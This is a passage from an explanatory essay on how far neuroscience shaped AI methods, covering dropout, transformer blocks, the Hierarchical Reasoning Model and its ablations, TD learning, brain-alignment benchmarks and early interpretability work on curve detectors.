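Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the random firing of neurons, but Hinton's accounts are more varied. In a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said the idea came to him at his bank, where the tellers kept changing. He supposed the bank moved them around because employees would have to cooperate to commit fraud, and he thought that removing random units would likewise break up "conspiracies" among them. The main paper on dropout, also from 2014, compares it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together.

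In a 2012 lecture, "Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning", Hinton connected dropout with neurons, but largely by using artificial networks to explain the brain. He argued that if randomly omitting units helps an artificial network, the cortex may benefit from sending random spikes instead of precise values.

In a typical version of dropout, the computer drops each hidden unit from a training example with a probability of one half. After training, it uses all the units but halves their outgoing weights, which keeps the average total input to the units they feed the same as in training. In the first experiments, in 2012, a standard network misclassified 160 of 10,000 handwritten digits. Dropout in the hidden layers cut this to about 130 errors, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well cut it to about 110.

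Statistics explains dropout's success better than any of the stories about it. A network with n hidden units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks that share weights, and the final network roughly averages their predictions. Dropout is most useful when a network might memorise a small training set. Google pretrained its PaLM language model without dropout in 2022, making only about one pass through the training text.

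### Inside a transformer block

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. It represents each word or piece of a word, called a token, as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of identical blocks. Let xᵢ be the list for token i. With one attention "head", and leaving out normalisation, a block computes:

qᵢ = Qxᵢ, kᵢ = Kxᵢ, vᵢ = Vxᵢ

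aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

zᵢ = xᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

yᵢ = zᵢ + W₂ max(0, W₁zᵢ + b₁) + b₂

Q, K, V, O, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and d is the length of each k. The first three lines are attention, which compares token i's "query" qᵢ with every token's "key" kⱼ. A closer match gives token i a larger share aᵢⱼ of that token's "value" vⱼ. If there are only two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The Boltzmann machine's formula gives the same two numbers for an energy difference of 2 at a temperature of 1, and attention extends that formula to any number of options.

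The last equation is the feed-forward part. Each row of W₁, with its bias, defines a standard artificial unit, which passes a weighted sum through a rectifier.

| Piece | Origin | Descends from the threshold unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Units in W₁ and b₁ | Weighted sum and rectifier | Yes |
| Q, K, V, O and W₂ | Weighted sums without a threshold | Partly |
| Matching queries with keys | Machine translation | No |
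| Shares that add up to 1 | Statistics and statistical physics | No |
| Adding xᵢ and zᵢ back in | A way to train very deep networks | No |
| Normalisation | Faster, more stable training | No, though the visual cortex does something similar |
| Codes for word order | Sines and cosines | No |

In the original transformer, the feed-forward part held about 2.1 million weights per block and attention about 1 million, so descendants of the threshold unit and their output connections made up two-thirds of the block. A perceptron's weights stay fixed after training, whereas attention's shares aᵢⱼ change with every sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio developed this kind of attention in 2014 so that a translation program could draw on particular source words. Attention takes its name, but not its equations, from psychology. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that it is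 equivalent to one update of a modified Hopfield network, but this connection played no part in the transformer's design.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely keep their architectures secret, so outsiders cannot fill in this table for the leading models of 2026. The designs DeepSeek and Alibaba published in 2025 still combined attention with gated feed-forward layers.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

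In June 2025, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, presented a small model whose success they attributed to a structure taken from the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on slower time scales than lower ones, and that feedback loops connect the levels. Their model, HRM, has a fast low-level module L, meant for detailed computation, and a slow high-level module H, meant for planning. Both are stacks of four ordinary transformer blocks, complete with gated units. If x is the puzzle and zL and zH are the modules' states, then:

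zL ← fL(zL, zH, x) at every step

zH ← fH(zH, zL) at every T-th step only

In the experiments T was 2, and the model ran L, L, H, L, L, H in one pass before reading the answer from zH. It then started another pass from the states it had reached, up to 16 times. During training it received a correction after every pass, a procedure called deep supervision, and learned when to stop. Wang and colleagues also linked the repeated corrections to brain rhythms that regulate learning, and the stopping rule to the switch between automatic and deliberate thought.

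HRM had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. In a press release carried by ACN Newswire, Sapient's chief executive, Guan Wang, explained the choice of a brain-inspired design by saying that "nature has already spent billions of years perfecting it". Wang was using the brain analogy as evidence for the design, an argument that holds only if the hierarchy is the reason for the score.

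Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance in direction i. Equal variance in k directions and none in the rest gives a PR of k. After training, PR was 89.95 for the slow module and 30.22 for the fast one, a ratio of 2.98. In an untrained copy, the two PRs were nearly equal. The paper says the trained ratio "closely matches" the 2.25 found between high and low areas of the mouse cortex, although it is about a third larger. The paper also calls the evidence correlational and says in a footnote that the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

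### Taking the hierarchy out

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles in August 2025. It scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then reports what happened when its researchers changed one part at a time:

- *Hierarchy.* They replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training alone. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.
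- *Repeated passes.* Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with repeated passes. A model trained that way did over 15 points better even when it answered after a single pass.
- *Training puzzles.* They trained only on the example pairs of the 400 tasks used for the test, omitting 560 other tasks. The score fell from 41 to 31 per cent, so most of the performance came from learning those particular tasks.

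The last result reflects an unusual feature of HRM. To solve a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification code, but not the example pairs. During training it learns a list of numbers for each code, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was absent from training. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted about 449 million of these numbers, 512 for each of some 876,000 puzzle variants. The advertised 27 million parameters do not include them.

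HRM's developers told ARC Prize in reply that supplying the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets, but that the codes worked significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not check this claim, and the reply does not concern the hierarchy.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, went further and removed HRM's slow module. An eight-layer fast module alone performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. All three work at an MIT centre that studies brains and machines together, so they were unlikely to be hostile to brain-inspired design in general.

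These tests count against HRM's hierarchy more than against its other brain-like features, since Wang and colleagues' list also included feedback loops. But, as ARC Prize points out, the Universal Transformer of 2018 already used repeated refinement with a learned stopping rule. An engineer could have taken the idea from there rather than from the brain.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung, kept HRM's loops but dropped the neuroscience. She complains that the biological arguments make it "incredibly hard to parse out" why HRM is designed as it is. She describes the slow state as the current draft of the answer and the fast state as the working that led to it. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network to update both. It updates the working six times, then the answer once, and repeats.

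| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two, with four layers each | One, with two layers |
| Parameters, without puzzle codes | 27 million | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The Sudoku figure comes from a version without attention, which failed on every maze. With attention, TRM solved 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus, still well above HRM. She also changed the Sudoku version one feature at a time:

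| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |

The largest loss came from sending the error back only through the last step of each HRM module, a feature that Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible. Ordinary training of a looped network sends the error back through every step. This requires a record of all the earlier states, which they thought a brain was unlikely to keep. The justification for HRM's shortcut assumes that a state has settled at a fixed point. The exact slope then contains the factor 1 + J + J² + …, where J measures how strongly one step's state affects the next, and HRM keeps only the 1. If J is 0.5, the full sum is 2, so the shortcut gives half the true slope.

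But Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM runs for only a few steps and has probably not settled when it applies the shortcut. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found that HRM violates the fixed-point assumption. Ge and colleagues doubt that the shortcut is especially brain-like. Diffusion models, which generate images, also avoid sending errors back through time. Within each module, HRM still sends errors from later layers to earlier ones, a process Crick had objected to in 1989.

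Her reading of the slow state also suggests a simpler explanation for the mouse comparison. If that state holds a draft solution, a hundred different Sudokus will leave it in quite different conditions, so its activity will vary in many directions whether or not the network resembles a cortex. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Fast and slow without a hierarchy

TRM kept some of what the brain analogy had suggested. It still has a fast state and a slow one, and it did much worse with only one. Later studies examined which part of this arrangement matters.

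Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared separate fast and slow networks with a single shared one, keeping the number of parameters equal. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Training details, including limits on how far the state can move at each step, made more difference. Their final model, with 13.6 million parameters, reached 59.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

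Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got rid of the two states as well. Their single state has 512 channels, and each is a running average of the network's outputs:

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output)

The rate a runs from 1 in the fastest channel, which keeps only the latest output, down to 1/49 in the slowest. The model computes its answer from the slower half of the channels. It beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Several time scales may therefore be useful after all, but Glass and colleagues give a statistical explanation, which is that passing results through slow averages makes it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. Adding more levels has not yet helped. Neri and colleagues gave HRM and TRM an extra intermediate state and saw no consistent gain, though they trained the models so little that hardly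 any version solved a puzzle.

All these models are now far behind the best scores on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified scores of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini cost $0.52 per task, compared with $1.48 for HRM, although HRM's figure includes training and Gemini's does not. The small models remain interesting because they learn from very little data. Their headline scores, however, come from the public puzzles, where HRM scored about 9 points higher than on the hidden ones.

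### Surprise and forgetting

Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google took a different idea from human memory in *Titans* (2025). People remember surprising events better, so they built a memory M that keeps learning while the model reads. For each token, the memory tries to recall a value v from a key k, and its "surprise" is the slope of the squared error. In the simplest version, where M is a table of weights, the update is:

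M ← (1 − α)M + θ(v − Mk)kᵀ

The factor 1 − α makes old memories fade. The rest is Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule, with the key as the input and the value as the desired output. The full model also carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, a technique called momentum.

Behrouz and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Each removal hurt performance, and removing forgetting hurt it most. This is a good reason to keep the parts, but it is weaker evidence for the psychology behind them, because momentum and shrinking weights are standard optimisation tools that would have been obvious to try without it.

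### Spikes and energy

Imitating biology may bring clearer benefits in energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, partly because a silent neuron uses relatively little power. Some neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate this by sending signals only when a unit spikes. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2 and reported, as a preliminary result, up to three times the speed and half the energy use of transformers on a small graphics processor. They had also redesigned the model to avoid most multiplications, so the gains are not due to the chip alone. Zhanglu Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated that a spiking version of a standard image network, run for six time steps, saves energy on most hardware only if more than 93 per cent of its neurons are inactive. IBM's NorthPole chip does not use spikes, but imitates the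 brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. In 2023 IBM reported that the chip processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology.

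## Did the brain analogy do lasting work?

Some people who know this history well hold that discoveries about the brain produced most of AI's main advances. Others think that engineers took a vocabulary and a few loose ideas from neuroscience, and that most of the useful theory passed from engineering to neuroscience.

### The case for a large debt

Hassabis and colleagues make the most detailed case for neuroscience, and two of their best examples come from DeepMind itself. In 2015 the company published DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. DQN stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them, a method called experience replay. In DeepMind's tests on Breakout, removing replay cut the score from about 317 to 10. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to a theory of memory in which the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays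 them during sleep or rest so the cortex can learn from them slowly.

The theory dates from 1995. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already used experience replay in 1992 to help programs learn from fewer trials. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind, but they also cited Lin and could have taken the method from him alone.

Their other example, elastic weight consolidation, holds up better. A network that learns a second task tends to overwrite the first. Neuroscientists had found that some synapses which grow stronger during learning then become harder to change, and that undoing the growth makes the animal forget the task. DeepMind's method imitates this by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

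E = E_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first task, Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered, and λ sets how strongly the network protects the old task. Each weight behaves as if a spring with stiffness proportional to Fᵢ held it at wᵢ*. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 from wᵢ* adds 5 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 10, but 0.05 if Fᵢ is 0.1. The idea of protecting important connections came from biology, while the measure of importance came from Bayesian statistics.

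Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Their examples are von Neumann's computer, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention, though they say the brain only "loosely inspired" attention. They also admit that the neuroscience guiding AI is often decades old. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. This would be a good test of skills that AI lacks, but a team could pass it without using any neuroscience.

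A group with some of the same members has since made a stronger claim. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience", and that engineers extracted each one from a specific finding. Their examples include temporal-difference learning, which they pair with the discovery that certain brain cells signal errors in predicting reward. But they also say that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised this signal independently, which would mean the two did not extract it from that discovery.

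Writers who trace neural-network methods to the brain do not always agree on the biology. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an otherwise sceptical essay in The Transmitter, links dropout to synapses that fail to transmit, while Hassabis and colleagues link it to neurons that fire at random. The essay links max pooling to inhibition between neighbouring cells, while Hassabis and colleagues link it to Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. When a method resembles several things in the brain, the resemblance is poor evidence of where its inventor got the idea.

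### The innocent eye

Gershman replied to claims like these in a 2024 article. He concludes that AI researchers were loosely inspired by the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from engineering to neuroscience. Besides objecting that convolutional networks contradicted the recordings, he makes a general argument about how anyone derives a principle from data.

A recording from a thousand neurons is a large table of numbers. Gershman thinks that nobody has the "innocent eye" described in *Just looking* (Gershman, 2021), which could see the principle in the table without a theory. An algorithm cannot replace such an eye, because somebody has to choose what kind of structure the algorithm looks for and interpret the result. Neuroscientists have usually taken their theories from other fields. Information theory gave them models of efficient coding in the senses, Fourier analysis gave them a way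 to describe how the visual system handles coarse and fine detail, and statistical mechanics gave them models of memory such as Hopfield's.

Gershman accepts that brain inspiration has to be loose, since no engineer could copy every detail. But he thinks an engineer can't decide which details to copy without already having a computational framework. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, agrees with him and calls AI's use of the word "neural" a remnant of the 1940s and 1950s.

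Fukushima's work fits Gershman's argument fairly well, because he already had a network that failed when a pattern moved and so knew what he wanted from the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel's work fits it less well. By Hubel's account, they discovered cells tuned to orientation by accident, when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving line onto a cat's retina. No theory had led them to try a line. Gershman's argument shows that data need interpretation, but someone with the right problem may still learn a lot from them, and how much has to be judged case by case.

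### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the program needs a way to judge a situation before the outcome is known. Let V(s) be its prediction of all future reward from situation s, with later rewards counting for less. When the program moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, temporal-difference (TD) learning makes this change:

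V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The quantity in square brackets, the prediction error, compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus a newer prediction, so the program can learn at every step.

Suppose an animal has learned that a light comes before food, so V(light) = 1. It then hears a bell followed by the light, but gets no food. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, TD learning raises the bell's value from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45. A program that learned only from the final reward would leave the bell's value at 0. Real animals do learn to respond to the bell, which is called second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues cite this effect when they describe TD learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal behaviour.

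Gershman compares two publications by Sutton and Barto on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990, which drew on largely the same experiments. Only the later one used TD learning, which Sutton had set out in 1988. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. Between the two publications, they clarified the engineering problem.

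The two learning rules support his reading. Like TD learning, the 1981 rule used the change in a unit's output from one moment to the next, but that output mixed reward with the prediction of reward. When food worth 1 arrived, the output rose by 1, and when the food ended it fell by 1, so the rule could undo some of the learning it had just produced. TD learning counts the reward once and takes differences only between predictions. This correction makes sense once V is defined as a prediction of total future reward, which is a mathematical idea and not an observation about animals.

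Gershman's comparison doesn't show whether Sutton and Barto would have spent those years on the problem without an interest in animal learning. He grants that animal studies inspired TD learning in a weak sense, but says biology played very little part because the important work on the brain's reward system came later. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology, so part of this dispute is about what counts as neuroscience. Sutton and Barto got a problem and some effects to explain from psychology, but nobody took the algorithm from a brain.

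### Methods reached without brains

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, came close to TD learning in 1959. His draughts program adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later positions. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto find no reference to animal learning in his work and trace his inspiration to Claude Shannon's proposals for computer chess. Similarly, control engineers had the calculation behind backpropagation before anyone used it to train a neural network.

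The best-known parallel to deep networks themselves comes from Kyiv. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method for building layered networks of polynomials, later called the group method of data handling. Each unit takes two inputs, u and v:

y = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v²

The network grows one layer at a time:

1. For every pair of inputs, use least squares to find the coefficients a₀ to a₅ that best predict the desired output. Ten inputs make 45 pairs.
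2. Test the 45 units on examples that played no part in the fitting, and keep the best.
3. Use the outputs of the surviving units as the inputs to a new layer.
4. Stop when the error on the separate examples no longer falls.

One of Ivakhnenko's polynomial units can compute XOR, with y = u + v − 2uv. By 1971 he had described an eight-layer network, while Rosenblatt's followers had no good way to train two-layer networks.

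The method trains each unit to predict the final answer by itself, so it discards units that would be useful only to a later layer. For example, two layers could compute the parity of four binary digits by taking the XOR of each pair and then the XOR of the two results. But if all 16 combinations are equally common, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 once any two digits are known. The best prediction from every pair is therefore a constant 0.5, and the first layer passes on no information about the digits. Backpropagation does not have this limit, because it can adjust an early unit according to how later units use its output.

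Ivakhnenko knew about perceptrons, and in 1971 he called the structure of his own network "perceptronlike". His work is therefore not a clean test of what would have happened without the brain analogy.

Statisticians provide a cleaner one. In 1981 Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published projection pursuit regression, which predicts an output from a list of inputs x as:

f(x) = g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + …

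Each term in Friedman and Stuetzle's projection pursuit regression takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a smooth curve g, which the method also learns from the data. The computer finds the weights w₁ and the curve g₁ that explain the most variation in the data, subtracts their prediction, and fits the next pair to what remains. A network with one hidden layer has the same form, except that all its units use the same fixed curve. A single term with weights of 1 and −1 and g(a) = a² computes XOR, since its output is (x₁ − x₂)². Friedman and Stuetzle arrived at the method by asking how to fit data with many variables, without any theory of neurons.

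These parallels weaken some claims about what deep learning owes to the brain. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) lists nonlinear activation functions among the features of biological networks that made deep learning succeed. A nonlinear function is necessary, but Ivakhnenko's products and Friedman's curves also provide nonlinearity.

Similar methods in statistics cannot show that deep learning would have arrived at the same time, or at all, without people who wanted to imitate the brain. Statisticians had projection pursuit for three decades and mostly used it on modest datasets, in a single layer. Perhaps they lacked the example of the brain, or perhaps fitting a separate curve for each term took too much computation on large datasets.

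With the transformer, engineers made progress by giving up a resemblance to the brain. According to The Transmitter's essay, networks with recurrent connections, which are closer to the brain, had looked like the way forward for language until 2017. Transformers dropped the recurrence. Zador and colleagues argued in 2026 that attention draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must allocate its limited processing selectively. But for a text of 1,000 tokens, standard attention makes a million comparisons per head in each layer, and it computes how much each token counts only after making all of them. The comparison also multiplies two sets of activities together, which is awkward for neurons, according to the essay, because they are usually thought to multiply activities by synaptic weights.

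### A reason to persist

The brain analogy may have kept people working on neural networks when the results were poor, even if few parts of the networks' design came from biology. The brain is an intelligent network of cells, so someone who accepts the analogy can blame each failure on the current method rather than the whole approach.

In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say that research on artificial neural networks was motivated by the observation that human intelligence emerges from many simple neurons working in parallel and learning by changing their connections. Hinton has often said that when his doctoral supervisor urged him to give up neural networks in the 1970s, he kept asking for another six months. LeCun said that neuroscience had greatly influenced both him and Hinton during a 2022 Twitter argument over how much AI had taken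 from the field, which The Algorithmic Bridge covers in *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*. He is much less keen on the analogy as a description of deep learning, and told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that "it works just like the brain" was his least favourite.

The evidence about funders is weaker. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a programme led by Hinton whose members included neuroscientists and computer scientists. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited this group with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. The programme's name suggests that the link to the brain helped, but it is not enough to establish why the institute funded the work. Olazaran's interviews with the people who managed the grants are better evidence of funders' reasons in the 1950s and 1960s.

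The existence proof cannot fully explain why anyone persisted, because everyone knew of it. Minsky built a learning machine out of artificial neurons in 1951 and later became the field's most effective critic. LeCun also had a practical reason to continue, since by the late 1990s a system based on his networks was reading more than 10 per cent of the cheques in the United States.

Belief in the brain as a model can keep people on a poor approach as easily as on a good one, but historians hear most from those who persisted and succeeded. Tobi Delbruck, who has worked for decades on chips and sensors modelled on nervous systems, gives a less happy account in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of the workshop behind the 2026 paper. "Slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back," he writes, because ordinary digital chips kept improving.

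### Dopamine and prediction errors

An AI system can also resemble the brain without being based on it. In the same workshop report, Blake Richards compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which both have to deal with lift and friction. Learning in both brains and networks requires identifying which connections caused an error, so the two may arrive at similar solutions. Hassabis and colleagues call such convergence validation. Gershman thinks it is a more plausible guide than inspiration, though neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good.

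TD learning is the best example. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in learning from reward. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing resembled the TD prediction error. For a drop of juice worth 1, with nothing to follow, the error is 1 − V:

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 − 0 = 1 | Fire more |
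| Fully expected juice | 1 − 1 = 0 | Barely change |
| Expected juice that never comes | 0 − 1 = −1 | Fire less |

The two sides were not wholly independent, since Sutton and Barto had wanted to explain how animals learn. But the behaviour they studied did not show which cells, if any, would carry such a signal.

### Networks that predict brain activity

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared a convolutional network with the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. They optimised the network to categorise objects, without fitting it to any neural recordings. They predicted the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of the network's outputs, setting the weights on some images and testing them on others. The network's last layer accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the responses, much more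 than earlier hand-made models did.

Scores of this kind allow for noise. If 40 per cent of the variation in a neuron's responses is noise that differs each time the animal sees the same image, a prediction can account for at most the other 60 per cent. A prediction that accounts for 30 per cent of the variation therefore scores 30/60, or 50 per cent.

Martin Schrimpf turned such comparisons into a public benchmark that began as his doctoral project, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) averages five of the benchmark's scores, four for successive visual areas and one for behaviour. As EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) summarises the result, larger models trained on more data kept getting closer to human and animal behaviour, but their match to neural activity levelled off. Better engineering therefore no longer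 automatically produces a better model of the brain.

The scores also distinguish poorly between candidate models. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that networks trained on different tasks, including judging spatial properties of objects, had very similar scores after training on a million images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also found similar scores for a wide range of models on scans of people watching videos. It then applied a stricter test, in which a part of a network that matches one visual area should also resemble each of the other areas as much as that area does. These patterns of resemblance were highly consistent from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

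*Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* reports that models designed by hand can still resemble V1, the earliest visual area of the cortex, more closely than deep networks do. Convolutional networks are also a doubtful case of convergence, because Fukushima took part of their structure from the visual cortex. Yamins himself argued at a 2024 symposium, covered by the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, that AI algorithms do not need the latest neuroscience.

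### Language models and brain scans

Language models would be a clearer case of AI benefiting neuroscience, as Gershman would expect, since nobody designed the transformer from the brain's language areas. In 2021 Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all of the predictable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. In her statement for Fellous and colleagues, Fedorenko now calls language models a "candidate model organism" for studying human language, which no other animal has.

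Later work casts doubt on what these scores measure. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other, so if a researcher splits them at random into training and test sets, a model can predict well just by tracking when each scan took place. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that a simple feature based on scan timing beat language models on such splits. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that targets whose correspondence with the brain had been destroyed still recovered 83 to 92 per cent of an alignment score, so at most 17 per cent of that score depended on the correspondence it was supposed to measure.

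*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set the strictest test. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random features and features shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarity between brains, and pass two further checks. None of the 146 final comparisons met all these requirements.

This is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds. The model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 prediction tests, so the analysis barely found the effect that earlier studies had reported. Jia checked whether the method could detect real structure by testing one brain recording against another. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed, but comparisons between different people listening to a podcast did not. Since comparisons between two human brains can fail this test, it cannot settle whether a language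 model resembles a brain. The result does support Jia's narrower point that a prediction score alone is not enough.

Convergence is therefore well supported for the dopamine signal, partial for vision and unsettled for language.

### The cases compared

The table rates the main cases on each of the four kinds of contribution. "Strong" means the timing and the designers' statements both support the contribution. "Weak" means there is a hint of it, or another source could readily account for it. A dash means little or no evidence either way.

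| Case | Supplied a component | Directed the search | Sustained people and money | Conclusion drawn from the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch–Pitts nets | Strong: all-or-none pulse, threshold | Strong | – | Pulses are propositions: unsupported |
| EDVAC's logical design | Weak: relays follow the same logic | Some | – | – |
| Perceptron | Some: changeable connections, then still a conjecture | Strong | Strong until the mid-1960s | Conscious machines would follow: unfounded |
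| ADALINE and LMS | None | Some | – | – |
| Hopfield network and Boltzmann machine | Some: Hebb's rule, feedback | Strong | – | Memory survives changes in detail: partly tested |
| Backpropagation and deep networks | None | Mixed: engineers had the calculation first | Strong for Hinton, weak for funders | Brains may learn in a similar way: open |
| Local receptive fields and pooling | Strong | Strong | – | Trained networks resemble the visual cortex: partly supported |
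| Exact weight sharing | Weak | Weak | – | – |
| ReLU and dropout | Weak | Weak | – | Random spikes may help the cortex as dropout helps networks: open |
| TD learning | None | Strong, from psychology | – | Dopamine signals prediction errors: well supported |
| Experience replay | Weak: Lin had it first | Some | – | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Some: protected synapses | Strong | – | – |
| Transformer attention | None | Weak | – | Language models process language as brains do: unsettled |
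| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Weak: removing the hierarchy cost little | Some: fast and slow states | – | The hierarchy explains the score: failed when tested |

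## Neuroscience ideas in the study of trained networks, 2020–2026

Interpretability researchers have better access to their subject than any physiologist, because they can record every unit of a trained network, remove any of them, and repeat the experiment exactly. From about 2020, several groups used this access to study artificial networks much as neuroscientists study brains. They borrowed neuroscience's methods, along with an old assumption about what a single cell represents.

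### One unit, one meaning

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, summed up what recordings from single cells seemed to show in five "dogmas":

1. To understand nervous function, one has to look at how cells interact, not at anything larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Each sensory neuron responds to a pattern that recurs in the animal's surroundings.
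4. A percept corresponds to activity in a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word does.
5. Faster firing means greater certainty that the neuron's pattern is present.

In McCulloch's theory of psychons, each pulse expressed a proposition. Barlow instead assigned meaning to the cell and treated its firing rate as a degree of confidence.

If Barlow was right, an experimenter can learn what a cell represents by finding the stimulus that excites it most, and can then check the answer by destroying or stimulating the cell. Researchers can do the same with a unit in a network. They can use software to adjust an image step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Setting the unit's output to zero is equivalent to destroying the cell, and adding to the output is equivalent to stimulating it.

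In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied such methods to InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their best example was a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. As a visual neuroscientist would, they looked at which photographs excited a unit, how it responded to drawn curves, and how its response changed as a curve rotated. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, and found units in later layers that build on the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

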